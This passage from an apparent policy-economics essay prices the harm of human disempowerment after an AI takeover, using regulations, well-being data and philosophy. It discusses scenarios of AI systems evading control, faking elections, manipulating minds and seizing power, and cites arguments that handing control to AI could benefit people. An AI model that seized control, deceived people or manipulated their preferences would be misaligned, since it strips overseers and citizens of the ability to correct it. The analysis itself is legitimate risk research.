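The detailed instructions are in Circular A-4. The Biden administration revised it in November 2023, but the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) ordered that revision revoked and the 2003 version reinstated. An agency analysing an AI rule in late 2026 would therefore use the same version that the Justice Department used in 2012. That version treats willingness to pay as the usual measure, allows willingness to accept, and recommends break-even analysis, which it calls threshold analysis, for important benefits that agencies cannot quantify.

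In an October 2025 memo, the head of the White House office that reviews regulations listed benefits of deregulation that agencies do not need to quantify, including "increases in the scope of private freedom". The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025), by Stuart Shapiro, a former analyst in that office, argues that the memo in effect tells reviewers to ignore evidence that deregulation is costly.

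The memo shows that US officials will count freedom as a benefit without putting a price on it. But the memo applies to removing rules, and an AI safety rule would restrict AI companies' freedom. An agency that repealed such a rule could cite the companies' gain in freedom without quantifying it. The memo gives no such allowance to an agency that wanted to introduce the rule to protect other people's freedom. A break-even figure would at least show how much weight either side was placing on freedom.

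### How AI rules define a catastrophe

Legislators writing a law about AI can list the harms that count without putting a price on them. In the United States, these lists have mostly consisted of deaths, injuries and damage measured in dollars.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

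A takeover in which AI systems run every army, court, bank and power station but kill nobody would plainly involve models evading control, but SB 53 also requires injuries or property loss. If the systems stole the banks and power stations, the loss would pass the $1 billion threshold almost at once, and the law would cover the takeover on that basis. If the owners kept their shares and dividends while the systems made every decision, they may not have lost any property under the law. A gradual takeover would be even harder to fit into the definition because it would not be a single incident.

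New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. If no weapon of mass destruction was involved, the AI system also had to act without meaningful human intervention and do something that would be a crime if a human did it. AI systems that gained power through lawful contracts and appointments would not meet that test, even if they gained complete control. The governor signed the act that December, after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

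The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has much higher thresholds. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A violent struggle for control would easily qualify. But a takeover that took the form of relative disempowerment could raise economic output, and then it would cause neither kind of harm.

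Other rules cover loss of control in its own right. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists loss of control as one of four risks that makers of the most capable models must assess. Loss of control here means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and no minimum number of deaths applies. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly covers models that might interfere with people's ability to direct or stop them. A bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems for dangers that include loss of control and a serious erosion of civil liberties.

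A sudden takeover that killed nobody would meet all three of these descriptions. A gradual one might not, because people could still be technically able to switch the systems off long after they had become too dependent on them to do it. The EU code also leaves developers to decide how much of each risk is acceptable, so a company can name loss of control as a danger without saying how many deaths would be equally bad.

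The two thresholds in SB 53 suggest a rough exchange rate between deaths and dollars. At the Department of Health and Human Services' VSL of $14.1 million, 50 deaths are valued at $705 million, which is not far from $1 billion. For lost self-government, the survey-based *w* of 0.14 and a VSL of $10 million put each takeover survivor's loss at $1.4 million, so about 715 survivors would together lose $1 billion. At Colorado's rate for a year on parole, continued for 40 years, about 1,730 survivors would together lose that amount.

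## Well-being data and living standards under rule by others

Economists can compare how satisfied people with more and less freedom are with their actual lives, whereas legislators, jurors and people answering surveys mostly have to imagine how bad a life without freedom would be. Economists can also examine how incomes and lifespans changed in countries that stopped being democracies. This evidence suggests that losing personal autonomy harms people more than losing political power, which does fairly little harm. Some people might even be better off after a takeover.

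### Referendums and life satisfaction in Switzerland

Switzerland's 26 cantons share a national government but differ in how much citizens can decide for themselves. In some, a few signatures are enough to force a vote on a new law or a large public expense, while in others it is much harder. Frey and Stutzer (2000), in *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, scored each canton's direct democracy from 1 to 6. They compared the scores with a 1992 survey in which about 6,100 residents rated their satisfaction with life on a 10-point scale. After allowing for age, income, education, work, family and type of community, they found that each extra point of direct democracy went with 0.116 points more satisfaction. The cantons ranged from 1.75 in Geneva to 5.69 in Basel-Land, so the difference between the two extremes is:

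**(5.69 − 1.75) × 0.116 = 0.46 points**

The average Swiss resident scored 8.2. Unemployed people scored 1.57 points lower than employed people with the same income. By this measure, losing a job lowers well-being more than three times as much as moving from the most democratic canton to the least.

The 743 foreigners in the survey are the closest match in the data to comfortable people under rulers they cannot remove, because they live under Swiss law but generally cannot vote. An extra point of direct democracy raised the share of Swiss citizens who were completely satisfied by 3.4 percentage points, and the share of foreigners by 1.0 percentage point. Frey and Stutzer infer that about two-thirds of the benefit comes from taking part in decisions and the rest from better government, which foreigners enjoy too. A takeover would remove the benefit of taking part, while the benefit of better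 government would depend on how well the AI systems governed. This split is uncertain, because the effect on foreigners could be zero and the difference between the two groups is not statistically significant.

Later research casts doubt on the whole effect. French-speaking cantons have weaker direct democracy and less satisfied residents, so language or culture might explain the pattern. Frey and Stutzer checked for this, and their estimate hardly changed. Using newer data, Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues found no robust link once they allowed for language (*Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*, 2008). Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter found no substantive positive effect either (*Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, 2012). Stadelmann-Steffen told Swissinfo that this made sense if politics is secondary in most people's lives.

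Every canton also has an elected parliament and government, so none of these studies included people who had lost all political power. The 0.46-point figure is probably too high for the change Frey and Stutzer measured, but losing all political power is a much bigger change.

### Freedom to choose what to do with one's life

International data cover a wider range of freedom. The World Happiness Report (2026) uses Gallup polls from 155 countries, in which people rate their lives from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible). Respondents also say whether they are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. The report's model predicts that a country's average rating would rise by 1.55 points if the share who are satisfied rose from 0% to 100% while income, health, social support, generosity and corruption stayed the same.

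If a takeover cut the share of satisfied people from 90 to 40 percent, the average would fall by half of 1.55, or 0.77 points. In the same model, GDP per person would have to rise more than thirteenfold to offset that. This comparison understates the benefit of money, because rich countries also tend to have better health, which the model counts separately.

The 1.55 estimate may also overstate the effect of freedom, since happiness may make people feel freer. Using the same respondents for both answers seems to matter little, since the estimate fell by less than 6 percent when the researchers took the freedom answers from one half of each country's sample and the ladder scores from the other half. Including people's day-to-day emotions in the model cuts the estimate to 0.73. The researchers think this is because freedom makes life more enjoyable. If so, 1.55 is the better measure of freedom's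 full effect.

Changes over time support the same conclusion. *Development, Freedom, and Rising Happiness*, a 2008 study by Ronald Inglehart and colleagues, found that happiness rose between 1981 and 2007 in 45 of the 52 countries with enough data, and that the amount of free choice a society allowed had a major effect on happiness. But choice in daily life is not the same as democracy. In *Happiness and Democracy, 1972-2008*, Inglehart and Ponarin argue that happiness and democracy support each other, but say that democratisation's tendency to bring happiness is uncertain.

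The ladder data also show that people can become more satisfied under governments they cannot vote out. China and Viet Nam are among the countries whose averages have risen most since 2006–2010, while the averages of most Western industrial countries have fallen. Answers to the question about freedom also partly reflect money. Gallup finds that people are less likely to struggle on their incomes in countries where satisfaction with freedom is high. AI rulers whom nobody could vote out might therefore hardly lower the share of people who felt free, if they gave people plenty of money and left them alone.

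### Turning satisfaction into a disempowerment weight

British officials already put a price on life satisfaction. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* recommends a central value of £13,000 for a one-point change in one person's satisfaction for one year. Dividing by £70,000, the Home Office's price for a year in full health, gives a yearly *w* for the gap between Basel-Land and Geneva:

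**yearly *w* = 0.46 × 13,000 / 70,000 = 0.085**

If people lose only the part that comes from taking part in decisions, *w* is about 0.06. Both prices in the calculation are British because mixing countries would distort the result. Dividing by the American figure of about $433,000 for a year of life would cut *w* to about 0.02, but only because British and American official prices differ.

The same conversion works for other changes in satisfaction:

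| Change | Points lost | Yearly *w* |
|---|---|---|
| From Basel-Land's direct democracy to Geneva's | 0.46 | 0.085 |
| Share satisfied with their freedom falls from 90 to 40 percent | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Losing a job in Switzerland, apart from lost income | 1.57 | 0.29 |
| Afghanistan's fall between the 2013 and 2026 happiness reports | 2.7 | 0.50 |

The third row matters because AI systems that ran everything might leave most people without work. But unemployment might hurt a person much less if everyone else were unemployed too than if all their neighbors had jobs.

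Among the countries whose scores fell by more than a point, Afghanistan's fell the most, which reflects war and poverty as well as Taliban rule. Afghan women, whom the Taliban have shut out of secondary schools and most jobs, average 1.26 on the ladder, compared with 1.45 for the whole country. If women are half the population, men average about 1.64. The gap of less than 0.4 points between men and women suggests that most of the misery comes from conditions that men share, although women's average could not be much lower when scores are already so close to zero.

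The conversion gives implausible results for large losses. At £13,000 a point, losing 5.4 points for a year is as bad as losing the year itself, so for a Swiss resident who starts at 8.2, a life at 2.8 would be no better than death. The average Afghan scores well below 2.8, and few people would conclude that most Afghans would be better off dead. The Treasury's price is more believable for small changes. It also makes little difference to the first row. If death is worth 0 on the satisfaction scale, losing 0.46 points out of 8.2 gives a *w* of 0.056 without using a price.

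### Lives worse than death, and getting used to loss

QALY scores explicitly allow for lives worse than death. Researchers often derive the scores by asking how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with some illness. If the answer is eight, the illness scores 0.8. Some people would rather die at once than spend ten years bedridden and in extreme pain. Researchers give such a state a negative score, based on how many years of full health would have to follow it to make it worth enduring.

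EQ-5D, a common questionnaire for these scores, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. In the British scores that Paul Dolan published in 1997, someone who is moderately anxious or depressed but otherwise well scores 0.85. Extreme anxiety or depression lowers the score to 0.41, and the worst level on all five questions gives −0.59. For someone who was in full health before a takeover, these scores would give *w* values of 0.15, 0.59 and 1.59.

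On this scale, *w* exceeds 1 only if rulers keep people in something like constant agony. A permanent, moderate anxiety about what the rulers might do would do about as much harm as the surveys suggest losing elections does. But the scores don't count any loss of freedom that leaves health and mood unchanged. The money value of a QALY comes from asking people what they would pay for better health, and HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) warns that answers to such questions are often biased or inconsistent.

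The people who supply the scores are mostly imagining an illness, and people who have one often rate it less badly. Psychologists once thought that almost everyone drifts back to a fixed level of happiness after good or bad luck, but longer studies have found only partial recovery from some losses. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee followed people in Britain who became disabled, and estimated in 2008 that they recovered about 30 to 50 percent of their lost well-being, depending on how severe the disability was.

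Nobody knows whether people would adapt in the same way to losing self-government for good. If people at first lost 0.14 of each year's value after a takeover, and soon got used to 40 percent of that loss, the lasting *w* would be about 0.08. The Swiss estimate needs no such correction because the cantons' rules had changed little for decades, so residents had had time to adapt. Children who were very young at the takeover would have no memory of self-government to miss. If asked today what they would pay to avoid a takeover, people may overlook adaptation, which is one reason *w* comes out higher in surveys about elections than in data on life satisfaction.

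### Income and lifespan after democracy fails

Disempowered people could also become poorer or die younger. Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt (2025), in *Democracy in Decline*, studied countries where democracy collapsed between 1999 and 2023. They used economic trends common to countries that stayed democratic to estimate what each country's income would have been without the collapse. On average, collapse lowered income per person by about 1.5 percent, and the loss grew to 4 to 6 percent after two decades. Most of the decline in income came from losing free and fair elections, and much less came from losing free expression or judicial limits on the government. Cuts in spending on education and social support seem to be part of the reason.

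The average is uncertain because many of the individual estimates are not statistically significant, and the loss is close to zero when the model includes the largest number of common trends. Even the upper figure adds little to *w*. Losing 6 percent of income from the start would cost an American earning $72,000 a year $4,320 annually. Over 40 years, discounted at 3 percent, that is about $100,000, or a *w* of 0.01 with a VSL of $10 million. The economic decline would have to be far greater to harm survivors as much as the surveys suggest losing elections does.

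The effects on health may be somewhat larger. In a 2025 review, the political scientist Maya Tudor cites more than fifty recent statistical studies supporting a strong consensus that democracies are better at preventing early death. In data from 1962 to 2002, democracies had 17 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births than dictatorships. In sub-Saharan Africa, babies born to the same mother were less likely to die after a contested election brought in a new leader, but not after an election that kept the old one. Another study linked a change to a fully free press with 1.6 more years of life expectancy, perhaps because journalists can report what governments get wrong.

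A survivor with 40 years left who lost 1.6 of them would lose 4 percent of their remaining time, or about 2 percent with later years discounted at 3 percent. This is probably too high for an adult, because life expectancy at birth includes the deaths of children. Democracies also don't appear to be better at preventing child malnutrition or vaccinating children. Cuba reports lower infant mortality than the United States, though Tudor thinks the Cuban figures are probably exaggerated.

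Dictatorships vary widely around their average economic performance. In every decade since the 1960s, they have been overrepresented among both the fastest-growing and the slowest-growing economies. The Chinese Communist Party presided over both the famine of the Great Leap Forward and China's later rise. A worldwide takeover would put everyone under the same rulers, good or bad, and leave no better-run country for comparison.

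All of these governments also depended on human workers and soldiers. AI rulers would not, so people could fare worse under them than the historical figures for income and lifespan suggest. But people could also fare better. Dictators often neglect schools and clinics because money is short and their supporters come first, and AI rulers with enormous wealth and no supporters to reward might have neither reason.

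### The case that people could be better off

Groups that lose power do not always become worse off. Britain's aristocrats lost much of their influence as industry grew, but their descendants got antibiotics, central heating and air travel. Most individuals have very little power and rely on the law for protection, since one person could do nothing if the rest of society turned on them. Many retired people live well on pensions and savings although no employer needs them. If AI systems respected property and the law, people might live in much the same way.

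In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson questions whether handing decisions to AI is a loss. He notes that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. Well-aligned AI systems, meaning ones that reliably act on human interests, could be better at everything that makes a good ruler, so refusing to hand them control could be a serious mistake. He compares human rule at that stage to letting a 10-year-old make big decisions.

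Davidson also doubts that people would become poor. Wages would disappear, but humans would still own companies and machines, and superhuman AI could invest on their behalf. If AI systems earned their own incomes, governments could take more than half in tax and give it to people. He expects wealth to become very concentrated, since only a small fraction of people own much capital, but he sees no reason for all humans to lose out unless AI is misaligned.

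Even misaligned systems might provide for people, because keeping everyone comfortable would take as little of the systems' resources as sparing people's lives. Giving 8 billion people $72,000 each would cost about $580 trillion a year, roughly five times current world output. In an economy a thousand times larger than today's, that would be about half a percent of output.

The World Happiness Report's model predicts that happiness in a poor country would rise by 1.76 points if GDP per person rose from $2,000 to $72,000 and healthy life expectancy rose by 20 years. If the share of people satisfied with their freedom also fell from 90 to 40 percent, the country would still be about 1 point better off, and *w* would be about −0.18. In a rich country where GDP per person doubled and people gained 10 healthy years, the same loss of freedom would slightly outweigh the gains, and *w* would be about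 0.04. These estimates assume that correlations between countries are causal. They also leave out the value of the extra years themselves, and counting them would lower *w* further. The estimates suggest that a generous takeover could improve life for most of the world's poor, by their own assessment, while leaving people in rich countries about as well off as before.

### What would happen if the rulers changed their minds

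All of this depends on rulers continuing to provide for people when nobody can make them. Britain's aristocrats kept seats in Parliament and the protection of courts while their influence declined. Russia's aristocrats had neither after 1917, and many lost their property or their lives. Retired people can vote, and courts and police protect their savings from people stronger than they are. Most foreigners in Switzerland could leave, and they live under laws that their neighbours chose for themselves. After a takeover, the AI systems would write the laws, run the courts and command the police, so property rights would last only as long as the systems upheld them.

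Ownership might also protect people less than Davidson suggests. If AI systems invested better for themselves than for their human clients, the human share of wealth would shrink year by year. He answers that aligned systems would invest honestly for people, and most of his optimism similarly depends on alignment. But people who had aligned systems could probably stay in charge of them. AI systems are more likely to seize permanent control if they are misaligned, so in most takeovers people would have to rely on whatever slight concern the systems had for humans.

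Suppose the average person in a poor country has a *w* of −0.18 in years when the rulers are generous and 0.50, the figure from Afghanistan's decline, in years when they are not. That person is worse off on average if the rulers are generous less than about 74 percent of the time, even before counting anyone who dies. People in the rich country would be worse off on average however long the generosity lasted, because their *w* is slightly above zero even in the generous years. Surveys of life satisfaction might not show whether the rulers were being generous, since AI systems that could manipulate what people felt could keep the scores high either way.

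## Arguments that losing power harms people whatever they feel

Several philosophers argue that a contented, well-fed but powerless population would still have lost something. Their arguments bear on *w* only if the loss falls on each living person, because present-generation accounting counts only harms to living people, even if the world as a whole would be worse.

### The slave of a kind master

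Non-domination is freedom from anyone else's unchecked power over you, even power that is never used. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit explains it by comparing three views of what makes a choice free. Thomas Hobbes thought people were unfree only if something stopped them from doing what they wanted. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that a prisoner could then become free by learning to like prison. Berlin thought freedom required every option to be available, like a row of open doors, including those a person doesn't want to go through. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but could shut any of them at will, so people can go through a door only because the doorkeeper lets them.

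Roman writers had in mind a slave with a kind master. The slave may do as he likes, but only while the master allows it. Pettit sees modern parallels in a wife whose husband has legal powers she lacks, and in a worker whose employer can fire her at will.

After a takeover, AI systems could interfere with anyone's choices with little difficulty or risk to themselves. Nobody would then be free by Pettit's definition, including people the systems never interfered with. To count this as a loss in *w*, an analyst also has to assume that this kind of freedom is good for the person who has it. Pettit defends that assumption mainly by appealing to the standing such freedom gives people, who can "look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference". Individuals have or lack this standing, so if it is valuable, each survivor is worse off for losing it.

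It is harder to say how much domination adds to the other harms. A kind master may turn cruel, and a slave who knows this has reason to be afraid, but an analyst can count both the risk and the fear without mentioning domination. Domination adds only the harm that would remain if the rulers were certain never to interfere and everyone knew it. Pettit's view implies that people would still be unfree in that case, but some readers will think that very little harm would remain. In the experiment where people paid more to keep a choice from another person than from a coin toss, the difference was only 2 or 3 percent of the stakes, which suggests a small effect.

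People also differ in how much non-domination they have to lose. AI rulers might end the husband's power over his wife and the employer's power over the worker, but dominate all four themselves. The wife and the worker would exchange one kind of domination for another, while the husband and the employer would mostly lose.

A gradual loss of control fits the theory less well, because Pettit thinks only an agent can dominate. He argues that a state does not dominate people merely by existing, since no agent created or maintains the worldwide system that makes states inescapable. If thousands of competing AI systems ran the economy and none could act for all of them, a person might be dominated by the system that paid or policed them, but not by AI in general.

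Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, questions whether people should want to avoid all domination. If living under a friendly superintelligence would be bad simply because nobody could overrule it, God's existence would be bad for the same reason, yet many people hope that God exists. Luck also imagines a decadent future humanity that sets out to destroy every alien civilisation. An AI system that could overrule humans and stop them would be better than one that could not. Luck concedes that this would not serve humanity's own interests at the time, so the example shows that domination can improve the world, but not that it does no harm to the people dominated. Parents are a closer comparison, because they dominate children partly for the children's benefit. But that domination ends when the children grow up, and Luck is not confident that a superintelligence would be the right sort of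 ruler.

### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines a machine that stimulates the brain so that someone feels as if they are writing a great novel or making a friend, unaware that they are floating in a tank. He thinks people would refuse to plug in for life, although life in the tank would feel as good as they wished. He concludes that people want to be a certain sort of person, to be in contact with reality, and to do things rather than just feel as if they were doing them. In a 1989 version, friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines, so distrust of the operators can't explain the refusal.

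This argument concerns a personal loss, because it is about how well life goes for the person in the tank. Nozick adds that contact with reality matters whether or not someone desires it. If he is right, AI systems would still harm people by deceiving them, even after making them stop caring about the truth.

A takeover would most resemble the experience machine if the AI rulers hid it. They could hold elections and announce false results while deciding everything themselves, and voters would feel as powerful as they do now. Nozick also describes a "result machine" that produces in the world whatever a person would have produced. AI rulers who did exactly what voters would have chosen would be a result machine for politics. Nozick finds such machines disturbing because they live people's lives for them. But if the rulers mostly left people alone, people could still write real novels and make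 real friends, so much of what Nozick values would survive.

People may also refuse the machine because they are attached to the life they have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine they were already in such a machine and could leave. When he told them nothing about life outside, nearly half chose to stay. Nozick asks only whether life in the machine would be the best possible life, not whether it would be better than a terrible one. His argument is therefore compatible with a small *w*, and even with a negative *w* for people whose lives are now very bad.

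### Contentment that comes from having no choice

Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* takes its title from the fox who decides that grapes he can't reach must be sour. People can likewise stop wanting what they can't have, without noticing the change. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) describes someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but who has been made satisfied by religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. Sen denies that this person is doing well. He also distinguishes being happy from judging what is valuable, since someone can still value a thing after they have "learnt to be happy and satisfied without it".

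Sen's example supports the claim that satisfaction can hide a person's loss, but it does not show that powerlessness is such a loss, because the person he describes is also poor and ill. Someone healthy and well housed under AI rule would be worse off only if having a say in government is itself part of a good life.

Sen's reasoning suggests that the survey prices may understate some people's loss. People in Chinese cities put a much lower price on free elections than Americans do, possibly because they have learned not to want what they can't get. But an analyst who corrects their answers for this is telling them that they don't know what is good for them. IEA's *Amartya Sen as paternalist* (2011), a blog post from a British free-market think tank, criticizes Sen's treatment of adapted preferences as dangerously paternalistic.

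In a cost-benefit analysis, an analyst can avoid part of this dispute by asking people for their preferences before a takeover instead of after it. Americans who now vote have not adapted to AI rule, so the analyst can accept their present preferences. Later contentment would show how well people had coped, but it would not prove that they had been wrong to want to avoid the takeover. A partial recovery like the one researchers find after disability would reduce only the felt part of the loss.

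Contentment that the rulers deliberately create, however, may reduce people's autonomy. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales, 2024) discusses AI systems that people might build to enjoy serving humans, but the same reasoning can apply to humans under AI. It assumes that autonomy depends partly on how people came to have their desires and on how others have treated them. In an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, Ann is a hard-working student and Beth is not, though Beth is thriving in her own way. A dean hypnotises Beth so that she wants what Ann wants. Although the two are now psychologically alike, Beth seems to have lost much of her autonomy, while Ann has not. If AI systems altered people's minds so that they welcomed AI rule, those people would seem to have lost autonomy in the same way.

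This would be a loss to particular living people, because the rulers would have overridden desires those people already had. Bales also suggests that making a servant happy about serving may harm the servant further instead of compensating for the servitude. But outside influence alone does not destroy autonomy, since everyone's desires have outside causes. Rulers who persuaded people honestly, or who taught children with the children's own flourishing in mind, might leave autonomy intact. Someone who thinks autonomy depends only on a person's present state of mind would say that Beth is as autonomous as Ann. An estimate that uses Greenblatt's death share should include only milder manipulation in *w*, because that share already includes the most drastic rewiring.

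### One vote among millions

It is easy to doubt that individuals have much political power to lose. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American's vote had about a 1-in-60-million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. At those odds, someone who votes in ten such elections has about a 1-in-6-million chance of ever deciding one. With a *w* of 0.14 and a VSL of $10 million, losing elections for life costs that person $1.4 million. If the whole loss was the lost chance of casting a deciding vote, then deciding one election would have to be worth:

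**$1.4 million × 6 million = $8.4 trillion**

Nobody values it that highly, so either the survey price is far too high or people value elections for some other reason.

Each voter might lose more than the small influence of a single vote, because each shares in the control that all the voters have together. If a company seizes a reservoir that 10,000 households own jointly, each household loses its whole water supply, not just a ten-thousandth of it. Pettit argues that citizens are free from domination by the state if they share control of it equally. They can vote, and they can also contest decisions in the courts, the media and the streets. People who lose such a contest can put it down to bad luck, because the system was as open to their side as to any other. People who disliked a decision by AI rulers would have no assurance that their side had had an equal chance.

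A sceptic can answer that the households lose nothing if the company keeps supplying the water. Much of the value of shared control then lies in being able to replace a supplier that stops. Voters can replace bad governments, and the African data on infant deaths suggest that the benefit can be large. People benefit even if their own votes changed nothing or they did not vote. A takeover would remove this benefit for everyone, though the loss would matter little under rulers who never made serious mistakes.

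Other philosophers say that democracy is not meant to give each citizen much power. Estlund, in *One Person, at Least One Vote?*, quotes John Rawls's view that political liberty "is not designed to satisfy the individual's desire for self-mastery". Kolodny (2014), in *Rule Over None II*, bases the case for democracy on social equality, and denies that democracy's value comes from giving people what they want or letting them govern themselves. Even a vote that never decides anything can benefit the voter by marking them as nobody's inferior.

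Inequality is a weaker objection to AI rule than to human dictatorship, however. After a takeover no human would rule any other, so people might be more equal among themselves than they are now. They would rank below the AI systems, but it is unclear whether that is as bad as ranking below another person. AI rulers would give orders and refuse requests, which makes them more like a human superior than like the weather, which few people resent being unable to control.

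### Losing the chance to change course

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 why permanence is itself a drawback. They considered whether to develop a wilderness that nobody could later restore. If people learned afterwards that the wilderness was worth more than they had thought, they could no longer use that knowledge to preserve it. Even someone who does not mind risk should therefore demand more from an irreversible project than from a reversible one. Economists call the difference quasi-option value.

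AI rule can be treated in the same way, with invented numbers. Suppose it would make each person $0.2 million better off than human rule in a first period. In a second period it would turn out well with 60 percent probability, gaining each person $2 million, or badly with 40 percent probability, costing each person $2 million. By the start of the second period, people would know which to expect. Leaving out discounting, the four possible courses compare as follows, in millions of dollars per person:

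| Course | First period | Second period, if AI rule goes well | Second period, if it goes badly | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rule forever | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permanent AI rule from the start | 0.2 | 2 | −2 | 0.6 |
| Human rule, then a choice | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| AI rule that people can end | 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 1.4 |

Compared with permanent human rule, permanent AI rule is a gain of $0.6 million per person. But people who are still in control can wait, learn and then choose, which is worth $1.2 million more than permanent human rule. A takeover that removes this option therefore costs each person $0.6 million, or a *w* of 0.06 with a VSL of $10 million. The power to end AI rule is worth $0.8 million, the difference between the last total in the table and the total for permanent AI rule.

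The option is worth this much only if people would learn the truth in time and then act on it. If voters could never agree to hand over power, even to excellent rulers, waiting would gain them nothing. Waiting is also irreversible for anyone who dies in the meantime, which is why Bostrom argues against delaying too long. In the example, permanent AI rule from the start would be better if the gain in the first period was more than $0.8 million.

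Counting only people alive today reduces the option value further, because a 75-year-old gains little from knowledge that arrives in 30 years. Adding 0.06 to the survey estimate of 0.14 would also count some option value twice, since people value elections partly for the power to remove bad governments. The survey estimate probably leaves out the option value lost when elections end permanently everywhere.

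### Paying for children's freedom and humanity's future

Many living people would pay to keep humans in charge after they die. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should count this "altruistic willingness to pay", the amount people would pay to uphold their moral commitments. If each American would give $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term prospects, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on it. As legal precedent, they cite a 1989 ruling in which a US appeals court struck down a measure of environmental damage because it ignored the value people get from simply knowing that unspoiled wilderness exists. People might likewise value knowing that humans will govern themselves in 2200.

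Such payments can count in a present-generation account because they measure what living people care about, not the interests of people yet to be born. Shulman and Thornley also argue that people are worse off when others override their moral commitments. This claim is clearest if welfare consists in getting what one wants. If welfare consists only in feelings, overriding people's commitments harms them only if they find out and mind, and survivors whom AI systems had made content would not mind.

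Double counting is a risk with living children. Suppose a mother would pay $200 to protect her ten-year-old from a takeover. The child is also a survivor with their own *w*, so adding the mother's $200 may count the same loss twice. Shulman and Thornley discuss a more general form of the objection, which is that people care about what others pay as well as what others gain, and these concerns cancel out if an analyst counts both. They reply that future generations will not pay for today's protections, so the objection does not apply to them. This reply works for unborn grandchildren but not for children who are already alive.

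What people would pay is also hard to measure. In a survey from the early 1990s, people offered about $80 on average to save 2,000 migratory birds and only slightly more to save 200,000. If people would pay $5 for any cut in the risk of takeover, the implied value of avoiding a takeover depends on the size of the cut the survey describes. A cut of 1 in 10,000 implies a value of $50,000 per person, or a *w* of 0.005. A cut of 1 in 100,000 implies ten times as much.

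Altruism would make some people less willing to pay to keep humans in charge. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* argues that it is wrong to favour humans over equally sophisticated minds just because of what those minds are made of. A reader who agrees might pay nothing to keep humans in charge, or pay to let AI systems take over peacefully. Because views on this differ so much, an analyst should report what people would pay for altruistic reasons separately from what they would pay to protect their own lives and freedom.

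### If self-government has no price

Immanuel Kant distinguished things with a price, which something else can replace, from things with dignity, which are irreplaceable. John Rawls held that a just society does not trade basic liberties for economic gains. Someone who thinks of self-government in this way may say that losing it outweighs any gain in other goods, or that the loss and the gain can't be compared at all.

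If the price were unlimited, any measure that cut the risk of takeover even slightly would be worth any cost, even closing every hospital, and few people would accept that. But people can refuse any sum for a loss that is certain and still accept money for a small risk of it. They do this with death, which is why the VSL is finite, and the curve for American incomes in the eight-country survey suggests that they do it with elections too.

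This does not address the view that self-government and money are not comparable. People who hold that view may refuse to name a sum in surveys, or may give zero in protest. Analysts often drop such answers, which leaves people who reject pricing out of the published averages.

An official who agrees with them can still rank some policies. Sen describes a method that requires no rate of exchange, in which one option is better than another if it has more of at least one valuable thing and no less of any other. Suppose two safety programmes cost the same and save the same number of lives, but one cuts the risk of takeover by more. That programme is better whatever self-government is worth. If the other programme saved more lives, the method could not rank the two, and the official would have to use judgement or ask the public. A break-even calculation like the Justice Department's could inform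 either.

A government could also set a limit on the probability of takeover and meet it as cheaply as possible, as engineers do with safety standards for bridges. The limit still implies a price for avoiding a takeover. Suppose the government stops at 1 percent, although another $1,000 from each citizen would reduce the probability to 0.9 percent. It has then valued avoiding a takeover at less than $1,000 / 0.001 = $1 million per person, a tenth of a $10 million value of a statistical life (VSL). That amount includes the value of avoiding the deaths as well as the lost freedom.

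## Break-even sums with a price on disempowerment

In the formula for expected loss, the bracket *d* + *w*(1 − *d*) converts a takeover into an equivalent chance of death. If half of humanity would die (*d* = 0.5) and each survivor would lose three-tenths of the value of a statistical life (*w* = 0.3), the bracket is 0.65, so a takeover would be as bad for the average person as a 65 percent chance of dying. A *w* of 0.3 is in the upper half of the range that the election surveys gave for Americans, 0.14 to 0.37. An analyst can use the bracket to correct a published estimate without rebuilding the model behind it. The estimate may go up or down, depending on how the model treated survivors.

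### Corrections in both directions

An account that counts only deaths has *d* where the whole bracket should be. Its benefits need multiplying by:

**[*d* + *w*(1 − *d*)] / *d* = 1 + *w*(1 − *d*)/*d***

An account that treats every takeover as universal death has 1 where the bracket should be, so its benefits need multiplying by the bracket itself. With *w* at 0.3, the two corrections are:

| Death share | Correction to a count of deaths | Correction to an assumption of universal death |
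|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 3.7 | × 0.37 |
| 0.5 | × 1.3 | × 0.65 |
| 0.89 | × 1.04 | × 0.92 |

If 89 percent of people would die, as one critic of Greenblatt's estimate calculated, counting only deaths and assuming everyone dies both give nearly the right loss. If 10 percent would die, counting only deaths gives little more than a quarter of the true loss, and assuming everyone dies gives almost three times the true loss.

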